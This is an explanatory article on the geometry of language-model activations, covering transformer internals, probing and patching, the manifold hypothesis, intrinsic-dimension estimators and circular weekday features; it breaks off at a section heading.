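# The geometry of learned representations: the data manifold and whether models can reshape it

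## Weights, activations and the shape of a set of vectors

A language model turns text into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, and computes its output from them. Each vector can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and the points for a group of related inputs form a shape, such as a tight cluster, a line, a ring or a grid. Researchers who study the geometry of learned representations want to know what these shapes are, how training produces them and whether they affect what the model does.

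They also want to know who or what can change the shapes. Training does, because it sets the numbers the model uses to compute its vectors. A person with access to the model's internals can overwrite vectors while the model runs, which is called steering when the aim is to alter behavior. Earlier words in a text may shift the vectors of later words. A model might also conceivably alter its own vectors to pursue some goal. These possibilities are easy to confuse because they all move the vectors, and telling them apart requires a basic understanding of how the vectors are computed.

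### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a good model continues with "Rome". The software first cuts the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are mostly words or pieces of words. The model then looks up each token in a large table, the embedding matrix, and retrieves one vector per token, which gives four vectors if each word in the prompt is one token. At this stage the vector for "Colosseum" is the same in every text.

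The four vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A four-token prompt therefore produces 128 vectors in addition to the four initial ones, or more than half a million numbers in total.

Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions, using several heads in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the vector at "in", the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position up to and including "in", multiplying matching entries and adding the products. It divides each result by the square root of the number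 of entries in a key, then converts the results into proportions that sum to one. The head uses these proportions to take a weighted average of the values, multiplies the average by a fourth learned matrix and adds the result to the vector at "in". If "Colosseum" received a large proportion, the vector at "in" now contains some information about the Colosseum.

The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a wider one, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, multiplies back down to the original width and adds the result. Write h₀ for a token's initial vector, a₁ for what attention adds in layer 1 and m₁ for what the feed-forward part adds. Then h₁ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁, and after 32 layers

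h₃₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₃₂ + m₃₂.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and later layers can use whatever an earlier layer added unless a layer in between has cancelled it. Each head works with a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so heads can add their results to separate parts without interfering.

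After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "in" by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities. If the model predicts well, "Rome" has one of the highest probabilities. The computation from tokens to probabilities is one forward pass. To produce longer text, the model appends a token and repeats the computation.

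An attention head at one position can draw only on that position and earlier ones, so the vector for "Colosseum" can reflect the word "The" before it but not the word "in" after it. Only the last position has access to the entire prompt.

### What training fixes and what each input sets anew

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training: the embedding matrix, the four matrices of each head, the feed-forward matrices, the unembedding and a few smaller sets. They stay the same for every user and every prompt until someone trains or edits the model again. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position while processing a particular input. The queries, keys, values and proportions inside each head also depend on the input. Those proportions are usually, and confusingly, called "attention weights", although the model computes them anew for every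 text.

Together the weights define a function, the representation map, from a token and its context to an activation. A model given the same text twice computes the same activations, apart from rounding. Any randomness comes later, when the software picks a token from the probabilities. If a different sentence comes before "Colosseum", its activations after the first layer will usually differ, even though the weights are the same. So a change in a point's position is not by itself evidence that the map has changed.

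A model can still improve its predictions using earlier material in the text, such as worked examples, while its weights stay fixed. This is called in-context learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adopts one measure of it from earlier work, the prediction error at the 500th token of a text minus the error at the 50th. A more negative score means a larger gain from context.

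### Seven points on a circle

The vocabulary of shape is easier to follow in three dimensions than in 4,096. Let seven points stand for the days of the week, Monday to Sunday, with these made-up coordinates:

(1.00, 0.00, 2), (0.62, 0.78, 2), (−0.22, 0.97, 2), (−0.90, 0.43, 2), (−0.90, −0.43, 2), (−0.22, −0.97, 2), (0.62, −0.78, 2).

The vectors for the seven days of the week sit at equal intervals on a circle of radius 1 at height 2. The straight-line distance from Monday to Tuesday is 0.87, and so is the distance from Monday to Sunday, so the days form a ring rather than a row. The distance from Monday to Thursday is 1.95.

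An arrow's direction is the way it points, regardless of its length. The arrow from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78, 0), while the arrow from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87, 0), which has a quite different direction. So "one day later" has no single direction on a circle, and adding the same arrow to every day would move most of them off the ring. The straight line from Monday to Thursday also leaves the ring, and its midpoint is 0.22 from the center, where there are no days.

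Researchers often compare directions by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Monday and Thursday have a cosine of 0.62 when measured from the origin, but it is positive only because the two points share the same height. Subtracting the average of the seven points, (0, 0, 2), removes that height and lowers the cosine to −0.90. Real activations can also have shared offsets that hide differences in direction.

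A subspace is a flat set through the origin, such as a line or a plane, that contains every sum and every multiple of its members. The seven points lie in a plane that misses the origin, and subtracting their average moves them into a two-dimensional subspace. The circle is a curve, so one number, the angle, is enough to locate a point on it. A point on a surface needs two numbers, such as latitude and longitude on a globe. Curves and surfaces are the simplest manifolds. A manifold of dimension k looks like flat k-dimensional space close up, however much it bends at a larger scale. Its intrinsic dimension is k, and the number of coordinates in the surrounding space is the ambient dimension. The circle of days has intrinsic dimension 1 and ambient dimension 3, and it lies in a two-dimensional plane. The manifold hypothesis is, roughly, the conjecture that natural data lie close to sets of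 low intrinsic dimension in a space of very high ambient dimension.

The circle is still a guess about what lies between the seven points, because a wavier closed curve would pass through all of them just as well. Supporting the guess requires intermediate points, or evidence that the model's behavior changes smoothly along the curve.

Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the entire residual stream, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and get a model with identical behavior. There is therefore no special reason to expect any single one of the 4,096 coordinates to be meaningful, whereas distances and angles stay the same under the rotation. Even distances and angles are partly a convention. Without the step that rescales vectors to a standard length before each part of a layer, the same argument would apply to stretching, which would turn the circle into an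 ellipse. The curve would still be closed and one-dimensional after any such change.

### Finding a shape

A raw activation mixes information about the word, its grammatical role, the topic and the language. To isolate the word, researchers run the model on many sentences that contain it, record the activation at that word in one layer, and average these activations. Whatever varies between the sentences tends to cancel. But the average can mislead, because it may fall where no activation lies, just as the average of the seven days falls at the empty center of the ring. This is an obvious risk for a word such as "bank", which has a financial and a riverside sense. The average also depends on which sentences they choose.

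Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to look at such averages. It subtracts the overall mean, finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then finds the direction at right angles to the first along which they spread out most, and so on. Each direction, or component, accounts for a share of the total variance. For the seven days, PCA returns two components with half the variance each, and plotting them shows the ring exactly. Jeffrey Elman used PCA as early as 1991 to follow the internal states of a small network from word to word through a sentence.

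A two-dimensional PCA plot of real activations is a projection from a space with many more dimensions, so it can hide structure. A coiled spring that is wider than it is long looks like a ring in such a plot, because PCA drops the direction along the coil. Points that are far apart can also overlap. Tuesday and Sunday, for example, are 1.56 apart but both sit at 0.62 on the first coordinate. Small samples can make a plot look more meaningful than it is. With seven unrelated random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, two components still hold a little over a third of the variance, because seven points can spread in at most six directions. Readers should check what share of the variance the plot shows, and whether the lines joining the dots come from the data or were added by whoever made the plot. PCA also ranks directions by variance, which need not match their effect on the output, so a direction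 with little variance may still determine the answer.

A probe tests whether a given property can be recovered from the activations. The researcher collects activations from labeled inputs, such as sentences marked positive or negative, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from them. A linear probe multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant, so it succeeds only if the property is available in a simple form. A more flexible probe may learn the task by itself. To control for this, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels.

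An accurate probe shows that information is present, but Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that this is a correlation and no evidence that the model relies on the information. Later layers may never use it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), on trials where a model gave the wrong answer, a linear probe on its final layer still recovered the right one 74 percent of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. Conversely, in the image models that count objects in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), swapping some middle-layer activations changed the count, though probes could read little from them. Structure that can be decoded but plays no causal role in the response under study is an inert representation, and a clear ring on a PCA plot could be one.

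### Testing whether the model uses it

Testing whether a network uses a piece of information requires intervening on the network. In ablation, researchers remove part of the computation and check whether the behavior suffers. They may replace an activation, or the output of one head, with zeros, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input. Zeros are the crudest choice because zero has no special meaning in the network and can push it into states that never occur on real text. The damage may then reflect the unusual state more than the lost information.

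One can also ablate a single direction, as in amnesic probing, which trains a linear probe, subtracts from each activation its component along the probe's direction, and measures the model's performance again. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites this method as the source of an early warning that a probe's accuracy may not reflect how much the information matters for the task. A drop in performance suggests that the model used the information, provided that the subtraction removed nothing else. If performance doesn't drop, the model may still have used the information, because a second copy may exist. On the ring, for example, deleting the first coordinate leaves the seven days with seven different values on the second, so one has to remove both.

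Ablating a head can make it look less important than it is, because other heads may take over its function. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss these backup heads and cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 70 percent of the missing effect.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different run. In the Colosseum example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one activation, such as the output of a feed-forward block, with its saved value. If the model's prediction shifts from "Rome" toward "Paris", that block carries information about the landmark that the model uses. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the information affects the prediction.

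The direction of the swap affects what one may conclude. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behavior into one that lacks it tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behavior, while copying in the other direction tests whether the original activation was necessary. If the answer depends on two attention heads together, restoring either head alone does nothing, but corrupting either one breaks the answer. If either head can produce the answer alone, restoring one is enough, and corrupting only one leaves the answer intact.

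Patching also misses whatever the two prompts share. Both sentences above are in English and call for a location, so patching will not reveal the parts of the model that handle English or locations, however much they contribute. The copied state may also fit badly with the other activations in the run that receives it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends combining patching with ablation, with prompts held back from the original search, and with control patches of unrelated states.

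The most useful variant for questions about shape, which Ferrando and colleagues describe, swaps only the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace. For the ring of days, we could take the two coordinates in the plane of the ring from a sentence about Tuesday and put them into a sentence about Friday, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. If the model then answered as if the sentence were about Tuesday, the plane would carry information that the model uses. This wouldn't show whether the circle matters, because swapping one day's coordinates for another's doesn't test the points in between.

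## What it means to call a latent space a learned manifold

A latent space is the space that contains a model's internal vectors, such as the 4,096-dimensional space of a transformer's activations. The whole space is flat. Researchers who call it a learned manifold mean that the activations a model produces on ordinary inputs occupy a small, possibly curved part of the space, and that training determined which part. This combines a hypothesis about data with a claim about networks, and each needs its own evidence.

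### The hypothesis about data

A million-pixel grayscale photograph of a chair is a point in a million-dimensional space. If a photographer walks around the chair and changes nothing else, the photographs trace a curve, because one number, the angle, determines each of them. If the camera's height also varies, the photographs form a surface. Most other points in the space look like static.

The manifold hypothesis extends this picture to natural data in general. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, credit it to work from 2000 by Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford, among others, and note that its validity is still debated. If true, it would help explain how models can learn from limited data. Covering a space with examples at ten values of every coordinate takes 10 examples for one coordinate and 10²⁰ for twenty. This growth is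 called the curse of dimensionality, for which Schulte and Rügamer cite Bengio, Courville and Vincent's 2013 review of representation learning. If the data vary in only a few ways, a network can avoid most of this growth.

The loose form of the manifold hypothesis cannot be refuted. A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points if it can bend as sharply as needed, so every data set lies on some one-dimensional manifold. A meaningful version has to limit the manifold's dimension, size and bending. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan supplied such a version in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013). According to *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018), they formulated a test of whether a data set lies on or near a manifold and proved that the test works.

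Their test limits bending through the reach, the largest distance such that every point closer to the set than that has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because its center is equally close to every point on the circle. Sharp bends lower the reach, and so do strands that pass close together. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, object that the test is unusable in practice because the original paper omits the values of key constants.

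### From data to activations

Let μ be the probability distribution of ordinary texts and F the representation map for one layer and, say, the last token of each text. Running the model on texts drawn from μ produces a distribution ν of activations. For any region A of activation space,

ν(A) = μ(F⁻¹(A)),

where F⁻¹(A) is the set of texts whose activations land in A. If 2 percent of ordinary texts have an activation in A, then A has probability 0.02 under ν. The claim about networks is that ν concentrates near a set of low intrinsic dimension. It could hold even if the hypothesis about data failed, because a network can discard variation in its inputs.

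Simple functions illustrate how a layer can stretch, flatten, bend or fold a shape. Multiplying one coordinate of the weekday ring by three stretches the ring into an ellipse. Dropping its second coordinate flattens it onto a line segment and merges Tuesday with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday and Thursday with Friday. No later computation on the flattened points can separate these pairs. The function that sends t to (t, t²) bends a line into a parabola. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Two ReLU units can fold a line in half, because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals the absolute value of x.

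The image of a smooth function need not be a smooth manifold. The function that sends t to (t², t³) maps a straight line to a curve with a sharp point, or cusp, at the origin. A smooth function can also map a loop to a figure eight, which doesn't look like a single line at the crossing, however closely one zooms in.

No such function can turn a curve into a surface if there is a limit to how much it stretches distances. Suppose it multiplies distances by at most 5, and we cut a curve of length 1 into n equal pieces. The image of each piece has diameter at most 5/n, so it covers an area of at most π(5/n)²/4. Together, the n images cover at most about 19.6/n, which is about 0.02 for a thousand pieces and 0.00002 for a million. Since n can be as large as we like, the image of the curve has zero area. The image can still spread into more linear dimensions, as a straight wire does when wound into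 a coil, so PCA may need more components even though the intrinsic dimension stays at 1.

Functions with such a limit on stretching are called Lipschitz, and Schulte and Rügamer prove the corresponding result for sets of any dimension. Linear layers, the usual nonlinear functions and normalization are Lipschitz. Standard attention is Lipschitz only if its inputs stay within a bounded region. Abrupt choices, such as sending an input only to the few highest-scoring parts of a network, are not, because two nearly identical inputs can produce outputs that are far apart.

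### Distance through a decoder

In some generative models, including variational autoencoders, the latent space consists of short codes, and a network called the decoder turns each code into an output such as an image. The decoder maps the flat latent space onto a curved set of outputs, so equal steps between codes can change the output by very different amounts.

The induced metric measures this. Let J be the matrix of the decoder's partial derivatives, with one row per output coordinate and one column per code coordinate. A small step dz in the code then moves the output by a distance whose square is dzᵀ(JᵀJ)dz. Take a toy decoder that sends the code (u, v) to the point (u, v, u²), which lies on a sheet bent into a trough. Its metric is

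JᵀJ = [1 + 4u², 0; 0, 1],

with a semicolon separating the rows. At u = 0 this is the identity matrix, so a step of 0.1 in either coordinate moves the output by 0.1. At u = 2 the first entry is 17, and the same step in u moves the output by about 0.41, while a step in v still moves it by 0.1. The metric also gives the length of longer routes. From u = −2 to u = 2 with v = 0, the route along the sheet is 9.3 long, whereas the straight line through the surrounding space is only 4 long but leaves the sheet.

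*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) uses the same formula for activations. But a language model has no decoder that maps a few coordinates to an activation, so a researcher has to fit the coordinates before computing J. The resulting metric depends partly on that fit.

### "Over its training data"

Writers sometimes describe the manifold as one that a model has learned over its training data. Only the weights remain after training, so the model doesn't keep the activations of its training texts as a collection of points, as this description can suggest. Even when a model memorizes passages and can reproduce them, the information is in the weights.

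The set also extends beyond the training texts. The representation map assigns an activation to every text that fits in the model's context, including new sentences and random strings of tokens. The training data shaped the weights, and they are the usual standard for which inputs count as ordinary. If the same model were run only on French contracts, the map would be the same, but the cloud of activations would have a different shape and perhaps a different dimension. A statement about "the manifold of a model" is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs.

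An item's coordinates in a latent space depend partly on random details of training, such as the initial weights. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, gives the example of two image networks that place "fluffy Persian cat" at unrelated coordinates, in spaces of 512 and 2,048 dimensions. He argues that relations between items, such as angles, are similar enough across separately trained networks that researchers can convert one network's vectors into another's without retraining either. If so, the networks share a shape rather than coordinates.

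### The cloud, the feature manifold and the path

In a language model, "the manifold" can refer to different sets of points. The largest, described by the distribution ν, is the set of all activations at one layer over many texts. A feature manifold is the much smaller structure that appears when one concept varies.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, makes the relation between them precise. He treats a concept as a space of values Z, such as a line for time or a sphere for location. A continuous function φ that gives different values different vectors then represents the concept, and the set of those vectors is its representation manifold. An activation is a sum of such contributions:

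x = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + … + η(ξ),

where η(ξ) stands for everything else in the text. If a sentence mentions a weekday and a month, and the model represents each on a circle in its own plane, the sum has two free angles and traces a doughnut-shaped surface of dimension 2. With many concepts the cloud has many dimensions, even if every feature manifold is a curve.

To recover one φ from such sums, Modell searches for functions of the concept that a linear probe can predict well from the activations, then finds the corresponding directions in activation space. He applied this to Meta's Llama 2-7b with the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, using half to fit the probe and half to test it. Linear probes could predict several functions of the release date and roughly separate the decades. So a concept with one coordinate, time, appears as a curve that bends through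 several dimensions.

Researchers also study the path of a single text. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) defines it as the sequence of activations at one layer as the model generates up to 15,000 tokens. Unlike a cloud, a path has an order, but it consists of separate points with jumps between them. It also does not have to follow a feature manifold, since many concepts change from one token to the next.

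Some studies pool the activation paths of many answers before estimating dimension. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) collected activations from answers to 50 school mathematics problems, with at most 30 generated tokens each, and estimated a single dimension for each layer from at most 1,500 points. An activation's nearest neighbors in that pool may come from the same answer or a different one. The estimate therefore describes a small set of activations from mathematical text and doesn't show how many coordinates a single line of reasoning needs.

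### Estimating intrinsic dimension

The most common estimator in this literature is the two-nearest-neighbor method, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017. Suppose that the points are a random sample from a set of dimension d, with roughly constant density around each point. The number of points within distance r of a given point then grows in proportion to rᵈ. Let T₁ and T₂ be the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. Once T₂ is known, the nearest neighbor is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius T₂, so for any ρ of at least 1

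P(T₂/T₁ > ρ) = ρ⁻ᵈ.

In one dimension the second neighbor is more than twice as far away as the first half of the time. In two dimensions this happens a quarter of the time, and in twenty dimensions about once in a million. The formula also implies that the natural logarithm of T₂/T₁ has an average of 1/d, which gives the estimate for n points:

d̂ = n / Σ log(T₂/T₁).

For five points with ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.0, the logarithms add up to 1.64, so the estimated dimension is 5/1.64, or about 3.

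The estimate fails on the weekday ring. Each day has two nearest neighbors at exactly the same distance, so the ratio of those distances is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the estimated dimension is infinite even though the ring is one-dimensional. The method assumes a random sample, and anything that makes neighboring distances more equal raises the estimate.

In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues applied the estimator to convolutional networks, an older design for recognizing images. The estimates rose over the early layers and fell over the later ones. In 2023, Valeriani and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in large transformers for images and protein sequences.

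More recent measurements on language models agree with this. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) estimates intrinsic dimension from the last-token activations of 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. The estimates peaked in the middle layers of every model, and in some models peaked again near the end. They were orders of magnitude below the models' widths, which were all above 3,500. The estimates in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) mostly fell between 5 and 38, for models with widths from 768 to 4,096. Mabrok found peaks between 19 and 22 in all six models examined, which had widths from 768 to 2,048.

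Low estimates are weaker evidence of low dimension than they appear, because the estimators underestimate high dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer tested them on artificial data of known dimension and found that the error grows rapidly with the true value. This is partly a problem of sample size. Mabrok had about 1,800 activations per layer, and in a set of dimension 20, halving the distance to the nearest neighbor takes about a million times as many points. No feasible sample gets close to the small distances at which the method is exact. The similar peaks in models of very different widths may therefore reflect either a common property of language or what an estimator returns for samples of that size.

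Schulte and Rügamer also object that the estimates rise over the early layers, although a Lipschitz network can't increase the dimension of its data. The estimates therefore can't be tracking the true dimension, even up to a constant bias. This argument is convincing for image networks, where each layer's representation of an image depends only on the previous layer's. It applies less directly to language models, because the last token's activation also depends on the activations of all earlier tokens. Its dimension could in principle rise from one layer to the next as it takes in more context, without any layer violating the limit on Lipschitz networks.

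Their explanation of the rise doesn't depend on the theorem. They ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through three language models and found that the distances from an activation to its 1st, 2nd, 32nd and 64th neighbors all grew by similar amounts over the early layers. If the two nearest neighbors are at distances 1.0 and 1.2, and both move 3 farther away, the ratio of the distances falls from 1.2 to 1.05. That change across a set of points would raise its estimated dimension from 5.5 to 20.5. The models' width can't be the cause, because it is 4,096 at every layer. The average cosine between activations hardly changed, but the activations grew longer.

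The estimates also rose and fell with the entropy of the variance, which measures how evenly variance is spread across the principal components by treating each component's share as a probability. The entropy is log 2 for the weekday ring, which has two equal components, and log 100 for a cloud with a hundred equal components. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the published curves probably show how widely the variance spreads over linear directions. The curves are still a real and repeatable pattern in trained networks, but a peak of 20 is poor evidence for a 20-dimensional manifold.

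### A finite set, and the choice of scale

A stricter objection is that a language model's activations can't form a manifold at all, because its vocabulary and context length are both finite. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of 1,024, which allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ different texts. Each text produces a finite number of activations, so the set of all activations is finite and has dimension zero. Schulte and Rügamer show that the dimension would still be zero if texts could have any finite length, because the set of all such texts is countable.

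The objection is correct, and it shows that exact dimension is the wrong notion here. Computers store activations with limited precision, so the same reasoning would give dimension zero to the activations of any network. Researchers need a dimension at a chosen scale. For example, suppose a ribbon 1 centimeter wide and 1 meter long has 10,000 ink dots at random positions, or 100 per square centimeter. Around a typical dot, a circle of radius 0.2 centimeters contains about 13 dots and one of radius 0.4 contains about 50. Doubling the radius multiplies the count by four, or 2², so the ribbon is two-dimensional at this scale. A circle of radius 5 centimeters contains about 1,000 dots and one of radius 10 contains about 2,000. The count only doubles, so the ribbon is one-dimensional at that scale. A circle of radius 0.01 centimeters usually contains no other dot, so the dimension at that scale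 is zero.

To call the activations a manifold is to claim, which can be false, that over some range of distances the number of points within a given distance of a point grows as a power of that distance, with a small and steady exponent. The range must lie well above the gaps between points and below the size of the whole set.

### Token embeddings

Robinson and colleagues tested a claim of this kind on the input embeddings, the rows of the model's embedding matrix. For each token, they counted how many others lie within a radius r and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. The slope estimates the dimension. On a manifold without edges, the slope should stay constant up to the reach. On a fiber bundle, roughly a ribbon-like set with the same cross-section everywhere, the slope may drop as the radius grows, as it does for the ink dots, but it should never rise. A significant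 change in slope (p < 0.001) is therefore evidence against a manifold at that token, and a significant increase is also evidence against a fiber bundle.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Expected by chance at 0.001 | Fiber bundle rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 19 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 0 |

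Robinson and colleagues describe the rejections as frequent and conclude that the embeddings don't form a manifold. But a test with this threshold wrongly rejects about one token in a thousand even if every neighborhood is regular, and the number of rejections is close to that in all four models. This comparison assumes that the p-values are uncorrected for the number of tests, which the paper addresses only in a table caption. However, the smallest p-value in each model is at least a hundred times lower than expected by chance. So a few tokens probably do have irregular neighborhoods, but the number of rejections is weak evidence about the rest.

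The paper's other argument is that the estimated dimension varies greatly between tokens. In GPT-2 at small radii, a quarter of tokens have an estimate of 20 or less and a quarter have 531 or more. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, so this variation would rule one out if the estimates were accurate. Some clearly aren't, because at least three quarters of the small-radius estimates in Llemma are 4,096, the full width of the model, and 32,016 points are too few to establish a dimension that high.

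Some of the rejected tokens have several meanings or grammatical roles, such as "affect", "monitor" and "wins". Robinson and colleagues suggest that such words may lie where differently shaped regions meet. They also acknowledge that a rejection could result from either a true break in the set or very strong curvature, because they estimated the reach by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens.

Robinson and colleagues prove that irregularity in the embeddings can persist into the output of a "generic" transformer if the embeddings lie in a manifold of small enough dimension d. The result requires collecting more than 2wd/ℓ output tokens, but no more than w, where w is the number of tokens in the context and ℓ is the width of the vectors. Mistral's median estimate of d is 48, which requires 97 output tokens. GPT-2's is 389, which would require 1,038, more than its context of 1,024 allows.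 "Generic" means almost any transformer in a mathematical sense, and training might produce an exception.

### Pieces, layers and clusters

Data can have geometric structure without lying on a single manifold. *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* credits Lerman and collaborators with observing that real data tend to fit several manifolds better than one. Brown and colleagues reported evidence for this in image data sets in 2023. Images of the same class, such as one handwritten digit, seemed to share a connected region, while different classes lay in separate regions with different estimated dimensions. An average dimension for the whole data set then describes none of these regions. Splitting the data by class doesn't resolve the problem with the layer-by-layer dimension curves, though. Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension separately for individual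 classes in an image network, and it still rose with depth.

Pieces of different dimensions may also touch, like a one-dimensional hair attached to a two-dimensional sheet of paper. Mathematicians call such a set stratified. Near the point of attachment, the set looks like neither a line nor a plane, and a word with two senses might lie at such a point. Activations could instead form tight clusters with nothing between them, and the apparent dimension within a cluster would then come only from noise.

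These alternatives differ in what lies between known points. A single manifold has paths between regions that stay close to real activations, but separate clusters have no such paths between them. Nearest-neighbor statistics describe only the immediate surroundings of each point, so they can't distinguish the two cases. As with the weekday ring, distinguishing them requires intermediate inputs or interventions.

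### Measuring distance by predictions

Mabrok formalizes the manifold picture for language models by hypothesizing that, at each layer, every activation the model can produce lies on a smooth, compact and connected manifold of dimension far below the model's width. He accepts the result on input embeddings but argues that regular structure emerges from the first layer onward, once the model has processed the context. His evidence is that estimates of dimension are low and a measure of curvature is close to zero. The hypothesis has the same weakness as the loose version for data, because the reachable activations are finite in number and some smooth curve passes through all of them. An experiment could refute the hypothesis only if it included explicit limits on the manifold's bending and size.

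The more useful part of the proposal is its measure of distance. Two activations can be far apart in the ordinary sense and lead to the same prediction, or be close together and lead to different ones. Mabrok therefore measures a small step by how much it changes the probabilities of the next token, using the Fisher information metric, a standard tool for comparing probability distributions. If W is the unembedding matrix, with one row per token, and p is the list of next-token probabilities at activation h, the metric is

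G(h) = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W,

where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The squared length of a small step δ is δᵀGδ.

For example, suppose a model has two tokens and two-dimensional activations, and the rows of W are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). At h = (0, 0), both tokens have probability 0.5 and G is [1, 0; 0, 0], so a step of 0.1 in the first coordinate has length 0.1. At h = (2, 0), the first token has probability 0.98 and the top-left entry of G falls to 0.07. The same step now has length 0.027 because it barely changes the prediction. A step in the second coordinate has length zero everywhere.

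An activation may hold information that does not affect the next token but does affect a later one, through attention from later positions. This metric does not capture that information. The formula applies directly only to the last layer, where the unembedding acts. For an earlier layer, we would have to trace a step's effect through the rest of the network.

The margin of an activation is the gap between the scores of the two highest-scoring tokens. Mabrok's framework predicts that the share of activations with a margin below ε should grow in proportion to ε when ε is small. On logarithmic axes the slope should be 1, and he measured slopes between 0.87 and 1.12 in six models. The agreement is good, but almost any smooth spread of margins that doesn't thin out near zero would produce it, whether or not the activations lie on a manifold. Mabrok also presents the rise and fall of estimated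 dimension across layers as support for his framework. This conflicts with the framework's definition of the step from one layer to the next as a diffeomorphism, a smooth map with a smooth inverse, because such maps leave dimension unchanged.

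## How training data gives representations their shape

The weekday ring has a counterpart in real language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week and the months of the year on circles in calendar order. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century also lie in order along a curve. Both models learned to predict the next token of ordinary text, so something in the text or the training must have produced these shapes.

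Engels and colleagues found the circles using sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a long list of directions and rebuild each activation as a sum of a few of them. They grouped directions with high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined the results with PCA. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components because the first tracked how strongly the group was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone than to a flat ring. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score for how poorly a group splits into simpler parts. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few other interpretable multi-dimensional features.

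A model can form the circle without being able to do calendar arithmetic, which is evidence that it doesn't form the circle for that purpose. GPT-2 has the circle, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", about as many as one would get by guessing among seven days. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly, and interventions on its circle changed its answers, so a model may still come to use the circle for arithmetic.

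### Directions, superposition and curves

The linear representation hypothesis has traditionally combined two claims. One is that each feature, such as "this text is in French", has its own direction in activation space. The other is that an activation is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …,

where most of the strengths f are zero for any given text.

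According to the superposition hypothesis, a model can represent more features than it has dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. The cosine between two random directions in it is typically about 1/64 in magnitude. To read one feature, the model can take the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. If 20 other features are active at strength 1, they add an error of about √20/64, or 0.07, which is small compared with a signal of 1. If 4,096 were active, the error would be as large as the signal, so superposition works only if few features are active at once.

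The weekday circle conflicts with the strict form of the first claim, because a position on a circle takes two coordinates and neither is a meaningful property by itself. Engels and colleagues call such a feature irreducible, meaning that no rotation splits it into two features that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be for a location, or that never occur together. They keep the second claim but let each feature occupy a small subspace instead of a line. They still consider the circle linear because it lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and call it non-linear only in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension.

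One can also describe the circle by giving each weekday its own direction, which is active when a text mentions that day. The seven directions can lie in one plane, with neighboring days about 51 degrees apart, and the formula above still holds. But superposition as researchers first described it would favor spreading the directions farther apart to reduce interference, and it doesn't explain why they would follow calendar order.

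### From co-occurrence to a circle

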